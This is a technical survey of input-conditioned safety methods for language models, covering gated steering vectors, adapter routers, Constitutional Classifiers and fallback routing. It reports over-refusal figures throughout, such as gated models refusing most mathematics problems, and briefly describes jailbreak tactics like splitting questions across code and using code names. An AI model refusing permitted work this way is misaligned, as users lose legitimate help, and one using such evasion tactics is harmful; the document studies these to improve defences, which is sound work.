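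1. Attach typical openings of refusals ("Sorry I can't") and of helpful answers ("Sure! Let me") to 100 harmless instructions, which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. Record the activations over these openings and extract $v$ from them.
2. Collect 4,050 harmful prompts, written by a language model, and an equal number of harmless instructions. Average the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and extract $c$ from these averages.
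3. Search over layers, thresholds and the direction of the comparison for the test that best separates the two sets of prompts.
4. When a user sends a prompt, apply that test once, while the model first processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, add $v$ at several later layers for every token of the response.

In both extraction steps, the vector is the first principal component of the centred activations, not the difference of means. This component is the direction along which the activations vary most.

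The test measures how much of the activation $h$ lies along $c$. It projects $h$ onto $c$ and takes the cosine between $h$ and the projection, which simplifies to

$$s = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The steered activation is then

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha\, v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength and $f(s)$ is either 0 or 1. (In practice, the team also applies a function that compresses large values of the projection.) With $c = (0, 1)$ and a rule that steers when $s > 0.5$, an activation of $(1, 1)$ has $s \approx 0.71$ and gets the full push. An activation of $(1, 0.1)$ has $s \approx 0.10$ and gets none.

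The search scores each candidate test by

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that the test catches, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts that it catches by mistake, and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts that it misses. It covers only the first half of the layers. The developer chooses the strength and the layers for the behaviour vector by hand.

For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, with steering applied when $s$ is *below* the threshold. The model is therefore steered on prompts that have little in common with the condition vector. The search selected steering below the threshold for three of the seven models and above it for the other four.

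Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of each that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat, 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat, 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
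| Danube 3 Chat, 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT, 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta, 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro, 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil, 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

With conditional steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Constant steering made it refuse 91.8% of harmless prompts, so about 1.5% of them probably met the condition. Zephyr had the largest increase in refusals of harmless prompts, from 1 in 500 to 34 in 500.

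These results are impressive for a method that changes no weights, but the test favoured it. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the same collection used for the harmless prompts that built the gate. The team measured refusals but did not test mathematics, knowledge or programming. They also counted a response as a refusal if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "sorry" and "harm", which could inflate all the figures.

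An explicit gate also lets developers write rules. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, legal opinions, crime planning and health advice. They combined these into rules, such as refusing any prompt that meets the condition for either hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing a comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one category, which might suit a health assistant. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is more distinct from the other categories. With fine-tuning, a developer would have to retrain the model for each new rule.

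### The failure on mathematics

Other teams later measured CAST on general ability. The table gives accuracy before and after they added it.

| Test reported in | Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaSteer* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 → 0.0 | 81.0 → 0.0 |
| *AlphaSteer* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.0 → 0.0 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
| *AlphaSteer* | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 44.0 → 0.0 | 79.0 → 0.0 |
| *ALTSTEER* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.8 → 1.4 | 74.6 → 0.4 |
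| *ALTSTEER* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.2 → 3.0 | 82.9 → 1.1 |

Sheng and colleagues attribute the zeros to the gate. They calculated $s$ for mathematics problems in Llama and found that most of the values fell in the range that triggers steering, so the model refused to solve them. They were testing a rival to their own method, so they had little incentive to tune it as carefully as their own. *ALTSTEER* also presents a competing method, but it used CAST's own search procedure. The search chose layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, a different kind of layer from the ones Lee and colleagues had used, and many mathematics problems still fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Both papers could be biased against CAST, but they are less likely to have made the same tuning mistake.

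In Llama, the gate opened when $s$ was low, which may help to explain the failure. A prompt can score low because it is harmful or because its subject has little connection to the condition vector. A search that compares harmful requests with everyday instructions doesn't test whether the gate can distinguish these cases. If this explanation is right, adding mathematics problems to the harmless examples might fix the gate for mathematics, but other unfamiliar subjects could still open it.

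A gate's false positive rate can therefore vary with the model and the kind of prompt. The same method that wrongly steered perhaps 1 or 2% of everyday instructions in one model must have steered nearly all the arithmetic problems in others. A check for over-refusal wouldn't have revealed this either. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, Llama with CAST still answered 90% of the harmless XSTest questions, only slightly fewer than before, but scored zero in mathematics.

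### Replacing the threshold with a matrix

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, computes the push from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should turn every harmless activation into zero and every harmful one into the refusal direction $r$. If the columns of $H_b$ are harmless activations and those of $H_m$ harmful ones, the two requirements are

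$$\Delta H_b = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta H_m = R$$

where every column of $R$ is $r$.

To meet the first requirement, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions that these activations use least. They use the same calculation that Niu and colleagues used for weight changes, but treat the weakest 60% of directions as unused and allow $\Delta$ to respond only to those. They then fit $\Delta$ to 2,000 harmful prompts by least squares, with a penalty on large entries. This takes about 90 seconds for the Llama model.

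A case with two coordinates shows the result. Let the harmless activation be $(1, 0)$ and the harmful one $(1, 1)$. The matrix must send $(1, 0)$ to zero, so its first column is zero. It must send $(1, 1)$ to $r$, so its second column is $r$. For any activation $(x_1, x_2)$, this gives

$$\Delta \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = x_2\, r$$

A new prompt with the activation $(1, 0.1)$ therefore gets $0.1\,r$, a tenth of the push that the harmful prompt gets. Under the CAST rule in the earlier example, this prompt would get no push, and a prompt with an activation just over the threshold would get the full push.

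The full method has the same structure. Because all the columns of $R$ are identical, the least-squares solution always has the form $\Delta = r w^{\top}$ for some vector $w$, and so

$$\Delta h = (w \cdot h)\, r$$

AlphaSteer always pushes along $r$, scaled by $w \cdot h$, which acts as a smooth gate. Because $w \cdot h$ is rarely exactly zero, AlphaSteer loses the guarantee that a harmless prompt gets the original answer. The advantage is that a small error in $w \cdot h$ causes only a small push, which may leave the answer unchanged.

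The table shows the results for AlphaSteer on the tests used for unconditional steering.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest | AlpacaEval | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.4 → 92.7 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 45 → 46 | 81 → 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.6 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 67 → 65 | 96 → 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 24.7 → 98.1 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 50.0 → 48.5 | 44 → 43 | 79 → 79 |

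The average of the four utility scores went from 67.1 to 67.3 for Llama, from 77.6 to 75.9 for Qwen and from 63.8 to 62.4 for Gemma. With CAST it fell to about 30 for Llama and Qwen and to 25 for Gemma. CAST also stopped fewer attacks, averaging 83.1% for Llama, 67.3% for Qwen and 73.0% for Gemma. (The jailbreak figures are means of the scores for the seven attacks. For Llama, Sheng and colleagues report averages up to 2.6 points lower than the means of the scores they list.) Each mathematics test had 100 questions, so differences of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance. The small declines on XSTest and AlpacaEval occurred in all three models, so they may be real. In the same tests, circuit breakers cut Llama's MATH-500 score from 45 to 18.

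AlphaSteer's harmless data included 900 mathematics problems, which may have given it an unfair advantage over CAST. When Sheng and colleagues removed them and refitted the matrix, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95 to 91, and the other scores hardly changed. The remaining prompts apparently covered most of the activation directions involved in mathematics. The team measured this coverage as the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the main directions of the harmless data. For mathematics problems, the share was 0.97 with the mathematics data and 0.92 without it.

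The method needs a large sample of harmless prompts. Llama answered 91.2% of the XSTest questions when the sample had 14,000 prompts, 58% when it had 3,000, and 48% when it had 1,000. With 1,000 prompts, its GSM8K score also fell from 84 to 46. Resistance to jailbreaks stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested only safety would not have noticed the problem.

AlphaSteer has no threshold, but choosing what share of directions to treat as unused involves a similar trade-off. When Sheng and colleagues raised that share from 60% to 99%, Llama resisted more attacks, but its GSM8K score fell to 33. Steering stopped only 2% of attacks that disguise a request by reversing its characters when the strength $\lambda$ was 0.4, but 99% at the chosen value of 0.5. The models tested had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

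### Steering with sparse features

A single refusal direction may also carry information about style or subject. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, separates an activation into more specific parts. It converts the activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the wording of a refusal. An engineer can raise or lower one feature's value to change the reconstructed activation.

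*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien et al., 2024) amplified features associated with refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better, but its scores fell on several general benchmarks, even for safe inputs unrelated to refusal. Even with a more interpretable vector, steering therefore still needs a condition that limits when it is applied.

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger form of feature steering with and without a gate. The method first runs the unsteered model and finds the features that most support the harmful answer it begins to write. It then generates the answer again with those features set to zero and, during the first part of the response, adds features associated with refusals. The test set was 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary professional tasks, such as a question about money laundering from someone who claims to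 run a crowdfunding campaign.

The gated version, REINS-Gate, decides from the prompt whether to apply any of this. It averages the feature values over the prompt's tokens to get a vector $v(x)$ and compares that with a vector $w$, the difference between the averages for harmful prompts and for other prompts:

$$g(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \cos(v(x), w) \ge \tau, \qquad\text{otherwise } 0$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the one that catches as many harmful calibration prompts as possible while keeping the false positive rate on the other prompts below a fixed limit. CAST's search has no such limit, so it can select a threshold that catches more harmful prompts but produces more false positives. The calibration set for REINS-Gate includes general prompts as well as specifically harmless ones.

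The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base as percentages. "Refusal features only" adapts the method of O'Brien and colleagues. Collapsed responses are degenerate text.

| Steering | Harmful responses | Clear refusals | Collapsed responses | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Refusal features only | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| REINS on every input | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 35.1 |
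| REINS-Gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 40.0 |

Amplifying refusal features alone did not increase refusals, and much of the apparent gain in safety came from the model breaking down. REINS worked far better, but when Ding and colleagues applied it to every input, scores fell by 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 on GPQA. Adding the gate removed almost all of that loss and hardly affected safety. Since the steering was otherwise identical, this is unusually direct evidence of how much capability a gate can preserve.

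Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a pretrained model with no refusal training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would add to a model that already refuses. It also shows only that the gate separates disguised harmful requests from exam questions. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are harder to tell apart from harmful ones, although Ding and colleagues report that REINS-Gate kept over-refusal close to its original level on harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

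### Using the model's own tendency to refuse

The gates in CAST and REINS-Gate look for harmful content. *ALTSTEER* instead checks whether the model is already inclined to refuse. It extracts a refusal direction $r_l$ at every layer by the difference of means, using only harmful requests, and averages the cosine with the prompt's last activation $h_l$ over all $L$ layers:

$$s_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos(h_l, r_l)$$

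It steers the response if this average is positive. The steering first reinforces the refusal, then gradually shifts towards an explanation and a safe alternative.

This gate almost eliminated the problem with mathematics. Every capability score stayed close to its starting value.

| Model | XSTest | AlpacaEval | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.6 → 93.6 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 31.8 → 32.2 | 74.6 → 74.3 |
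| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.8 → 95.2 | 50.0 → 51.1 | 47.2 → 48.0 | 82.9 → 83.2 |

Averaging over the layers was important because when the researchers used only the layer at which they steer, Qwen's gate opened for essentially every prompt, harmful or not. Accuracy is also sensitive to the threshold. For Qwen, a threshold of 0 classified 92.0% of prompts correctly. At −0.1, the gate opened for most harmless prompts, and accuracy fell to 44.1%. At +0.2, it opened for only 1% of harmful prompts.

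The choice of signal also limits what the method can do for safety. A gate that opens when the model is about to refuse will tend to stay shut when the model is about to comply, which is when an extra defence is most useful. *ALTSTEER* reports that Llama refused 93.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, before steering and 92.3% after. The method does improve the refusals the model already gives. Across four sets of harmful requests, steering raised the share of Llama's responses that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%.

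Some of the alternatives were not safe. Among Llama's responses that offered an alternative, the share containing information that could help with the harmful request rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Responses offering alternatives also became much more common, so the share of all responses that offered one and contained such information rose from about 2% to about 13%. Tests of mathematics or instruction following would not detect this change, so a method can preserve general ability while making some answers less safe.

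### Harm that a model detects but does not refuse

CAST's gate opened by mistake on mathematics, but a threshold can also miss harmful requests in some languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and German, but 43.9% in six languages with very little, such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

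To test whether the models had failed to detect that the requests were harmful, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones in ten well-resourced languages. They then scored prompts in other languages by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals in the well-resourced languages, so the models' refusals appear to depend on it.

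The information was therefore present, but harmful prompts in the low-resource languages had lower scores, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, the models refused more of these prompts, though the researchers had to add more of it than in English and the models still answered some. A threshold chosen on English prompts would be too high for many of these languages even if the signal were good.

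The researchers' own method uses a small classifier trained on the well-resourced languages and adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier classifies a prompt as harmful, the method adds the direction. Otherwise, it removes the direction, so it intervenes on every input. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering to each prompt. All three methods used the same data.

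| Steering | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| Aziz and colleagues' method | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

This is a third test of CAST by a team with a competing method, and CAST again did poorly. It made the models refuse more harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests rose by about as much. Most of that increase came from Llama, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from about 6% to 30%. CAST had little effect on Qwen or Gemma.

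With the examples from the target language, the method of Aziz and colleagues raised the difference between Llama's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from 26.6 points to 41.5, but without them it lowered the difference to 19.0. The method added 0.7% to 2.2% to the time needed to generate a response, compared with 3.4% to 13.6% for CAST.

General ability is harder to judge from this study. The team tested it with a translated version of MMLU in four of the languages, and average accuracy changed by less than 1 point. But the models started at 23% to 35%, and guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%, so in several cases they had almost no measured ability to lose.

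Gemma still answered some harmful requests, and the classifier had marked 93.7% of these as harmless. Among the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly marked 67.8% as harmful, but steering had failed to produce a refusal. A more accurate classifier would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures, but most of Qwen's would need a different or stronger intervention.

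## Classifiers, routers and adapters that switch on by input

A steering vector pushes activations in a fixed direction, so its gate can only vary how strongly it pushes. Developers can also train the part that the gate switches on. Some train adapters inside the model together with a router, a small network that sets how much each adapter contributes for a given input. Others leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier that can stop an answer or send the request to a different model.

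### MoGU: a willing and an unwilling variant

*MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mixed two extreme variants of the same model. Its three-step training used 300 harmless and 300 harmful instructions, each paired with both a compliant answer and a refusal.

1. Train a LoRA adapter on harmful instructions with compliant answers. The resulting variant, the glad responder, should agree to anything.
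2. Train a second adapter on harmless instructions with refusals. This variant, the unwilling responder, should refuse everything.
3. Freeze both adapters and train a router to favour the glad responder on harmless instructions and the unwilling responder on harmful ones.

The adapters change one matrix $W$ in each layer, which produces the output of the attention block (the part that brings in information from earlier tokens). The router reads the activation $h$ that enters this matrix and computes two weights, $w_g$ and $w_u$, both between 0 and 1, for each token. If the adapters add $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_u$ to the matrix, the mixed output is

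$$w_g\,(W + \Delta_g)h + w_u\,(W + \Delta_u)h$$

Even perfect routing does not restore the original model. With $w_g = 1$ and $w_u = 0$, the output is $(W + \Delta_g)h$, which comes from the variant that complies with any request.

To save time, the team used the mixture only for the first five tokens of each response and generated the rest with the original model. Five tokens are usually enough to produce a refusal because, as Qi and colleagues found, a model tends to finish a refusal once it has started one. For the same reason, a mistake in those five tokens can make the model refuse a harmless prompt.

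The table's jailbreak column shows the average success rate of five attack methods. The quality column shows GPT-4's average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to 800 harmless instructions. The last column shows how many of those answers contained a common refusal phrase.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Answer quality | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.8% → 0.5% | 3.87 → 3.87 | 14.00% → 16.50% |
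| Vicuna-7B | 46.6% → 3.2% | 3.89 → 3.68 | 3.63% → 2.05% |
| Falcon-7B | 70.6% → 11.0% | 3.03 → 3.02 | 3.13% → 4.88% |

Vicuna's final refusal figure of 2.05% is probably a misprint, since 2.05% of 800 answers is 16.4, which isn't a whole number. A rate of 20.50% would be exactly 164 answers and would help explain why Vicuna's quality rating fell.

A follow-up led by the same researcher supports this reading. In *MoGU V2*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) retested the original method and found refusal phrases in 22.88% of Vicuna's answers to harmless instructions. Their revised method puts routers only in the later half of the layers, where a simple classifier could best separate harmful from harmless prompts. It also trains small additions to other attention matrices alongside the routers, so that the activations can adapt to the routers. The table shows the share of harmless instructions that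 drew a refusal phrase.

| Model | Unmodified | MoGU | MoGU V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.88% | 21.38% | 14.00% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.75% | 22.88% | 6.75% |
| Falcon-7B | 4.50% | 5.50% | 3.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.50% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.13% | 31.00% | 10.50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.88% | 17.50% | 11.75% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.38% | 14.75% | 13.63% |

The original router worked well for some models and badly for others. The revised one removed most of the over-refusal in Vicuna and Qwen2-7B, but Phi-3.5-mini still used refusal phrases four times as often as before. The 2024 paper's list of refusal phrases includes "Sorry" and "I do not", which can occur in helpful answers, so the absolute rates may be too high, but that would not explain increases as large as Qwen2-7B's. For these models, both papers measured usefulness with ratings and refusal phrases, which are poor measures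 of mathematical or programming ability.

### SafeMoE: adapters trained on harmful answers

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeMoE, which has up to 18 adapters. The team trained each adapter only on harmful responses from one category, such as cybercrime or animal abuse. They reasoned that harmful answers contain detailed knowledge of a subject, which a model could also use in a safe and informative answer.

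They then froze the adapters and trained a router at each layer on 800 safe answers from GPT-4, covering four of the categories. For each token, the router scores every adapter, picks the top two and adds their outputs to that of the original matrix:

$$h' = Wh + w_1 B_1A_1h + w_2 B_2A_2h, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

With 18 adapters on Mistral-7B, the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, and the average informativeness rating rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. Ordinary SFT on the same 800 answers left the share of safe responses at 12% to 20% in the four categories.

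The design also works without harmful data. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues replaced the harmful adapters with ones trained on 8,000 safe answers, the model was about as safe and slightly more informative. Adapters trained on only 800 safe answers reached 73.1% safety, compared with about 83% for four harmful adapters and the same 800 answers. The argument for harmful data is therefore that it is easier to obtain. GPT-4 refused about 75% of the team's requests for safe, informative answers, so collecting even 800 took repeated attempts.

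Harmless prompts also pass through the harmful adapters. On the hard prompts from OR-Bench, the adapted model refused 1.86%, compared with 1.33% for the original Mistral-7B, which refused few prompts of any kind. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 0.37 to 0.55, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4% to 8%. The low starting win rate suggests that the original model answered questions poorly, so it had room to improve in ways unrelated to safety. The team acknowledges trade-offs on MMLU and GSM8K, which test knowledge and arithmetic, where an alignment tax would be easiest to recognise.

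### Why mixing gives no guarantee

An on-off gate returns the unmodified model's answer for every input that doesn't trigger it. MoGU and SafeMoE don't guarantee that answer for harmless inputs. MoGU's weights come from a function that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, and even at those limits the output would come from one of its variants, not from the unmodified model. SafeMoE's two weights always add up to 1, so the router can shift weight between the adapters but cannot switch both off.

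A small change in the activations can still produce a different answer. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.40 and another 0.39. A slight shift can reverse their order, so the model continues from a different token. The new answer may be just as good, but a developer has to test whether it is.

Routers can also misroute harmless inputs after other parts of the model change. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied models that normally route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They identified the experts that successful jailbreaks activated most and trained them to refuse. This changed the activations that reached later routers, which began to send more harmless requests to the experts that now refused more. In one test, the over-refusal rate on XSTest was 0.12 higher when the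 team skipped a further step that retrains the routers.

A router could provide the guarantee if it had a third option that used only the original weights, and if it kept using that option for the whole response. But SafeMoE might not work if it chooses only once per response. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues chose one adapter based on the last token of the prompt and used it throughout, the responses became unsafe again.

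### Constitutional Classifiers

An on-off gate is easier to build with a classifier outside the model. If the classifier flags neither the request nor the answer, the user gets the model's normal output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such classifiers from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

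1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and rephrase this text and add known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text from contractors and fine-tunes two language models on the whole collection, one to classify inputs and one to classify outputs.

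The permitted list reduces false positives by supplying harmless examples close to the boundary. These examples serve the same purpose as the harmless request in the two-weight example.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier runs as the model writes and estimates after each token how likely the full response is to be harmful. The system stops the response if any estimate passes a threshold, so a single high estimate ends a harmless answer even if later estimates would have been low.

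The first version was too strict, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, but it resisted attack. Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted one that worked on all ten. In a later account of these classifiers, Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

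For the second version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted list, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller classifier model. With a constitution on chemical weapons, the system blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

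The increase of 0.38 points is only 19 conversations in that sample, so the estimate is rough. It is also an average over all subjects, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. The same method wrongly flagged more traffic, about 1.74%, when the constitution was broadened to cover all four kinds of weapon.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The input classifier had missed harmful questions that attackers split into pieces across a computer program. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not interpret the code names that attackers made the model use for chemicals. The exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute.

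A two-stage cascade reduced the compute required. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag leads to another check, not a refusal.

If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the first version of the cascade had a first stage that cost about a third of a unit and passed on 10% of traffic. The average cost was

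$$0.333 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433$$

The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of this compute. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed, using trained weights. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so the average compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's.

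During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one unusual word would not mark a whole answer as harmful. The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
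|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. If the oldest system in the table added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the newest would add less than 1%.

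Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% in the table is a fairer comparison, because the 2025 figure came from conversations instead of single queries and from classifiers with a different constitution and looser thresholds. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused fewer queries than the final system, so the main benefit of the probe is that it uses little compute.

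The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the classifiers ran in the background without affecting users. It counts all flagged queries, including any that were actually harmful, so the false positive rate must be slightly lower. It covers one area of risk and excludes refusals by the model itself, which can be far more common on prompts that sound dangerous.

### How many flags are mistakes

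When harmful prompts are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be mistakes even at a false positive rate of 0.05%. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. A million prompts then include 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless ones, and the classifier flags about 500 of the harmless ones. Even if it also flags all 100 harmful prompts, only about one flag in six is correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the classifier catches a share $t$ of them and the false positive rate is $f$, then

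$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps $f$ at 0.05% and varies how common harmful prompts are.

| Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts per million | Harmless prompts flagged per million | Correct flags, if the classifier catches every harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 500 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 500 | 17% |
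| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The classifier flags about the same number of harmless prompts whether attacks are common or rare, so its effect on harmless users hardly changes. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% before correct flags were as common as mistaken ones.

The same arithmetic shows why the first stage of a cascade can't refuse requests by itself. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the probe in the final system sends about 550 to the second check, which clears more than 99% of them, so the whole system flags about 5.

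These averages also don't show which users the mistakes affect. If mistakes were spread evenly, a person who sent 50 prompts a day would encounter one about every 40 days. In practice, someone who asks for recipes may never encounter one, while a chemistry student may encounter several in a week.

### Handing the request to another model

Many flagged prompts are harmless, and a system that blocks them loses the whole answer. If it sends them to a less capable model instead, it loses only the difference between the two models. With a false positive rate of $f$, a main model with accuracy $A_1$ and a fallback model with accuracy $A_2$, accuracy on a test falls by $f\,(A_1 - A_2)$, if false positives are unrelated to difficulty. In the earlier example, a gate that wrongly blocked 2% of questions lowered a model's 80% accuracy by 1.6 points. Sending those questions to a fallback model with 70%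 accuracy would lower it by only 0.2 points.

Routing requests to a second model works as a safety measure only if that model can't give dangerous help of the same quality. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that detect suspicious activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. For some later models, OpenAI runs extra checks that can delay an answer, and offers the user a faster, less capable model in the meantime.

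Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar arrangement, in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged queries. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about offensive cybersecurity now go to Opus 4.8, and those about risky biology or certain kinds of AI development go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning instead of rerouting them.

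A false positive can affect more than one answer, because after a switch the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never wrote can cause a switch. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

These differences complicate measurements of general ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of Fable 5, explains that Opus 4.8 answered the flagged test questions in Anthropic's own apps. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the substitution in a separate log rather than in the answer. The same questions produced refusals through the API. A benchmark score for Fable 5 could therefore include Opus 4.8's answers if the test was run in the apps, or count refusals as errors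 if it was run through the API.

### What companies publish about false positives

Anthropic accepted many false positives at launch. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, meaning that the classifiers block some probably harmless requests in case a few are dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming work more often.

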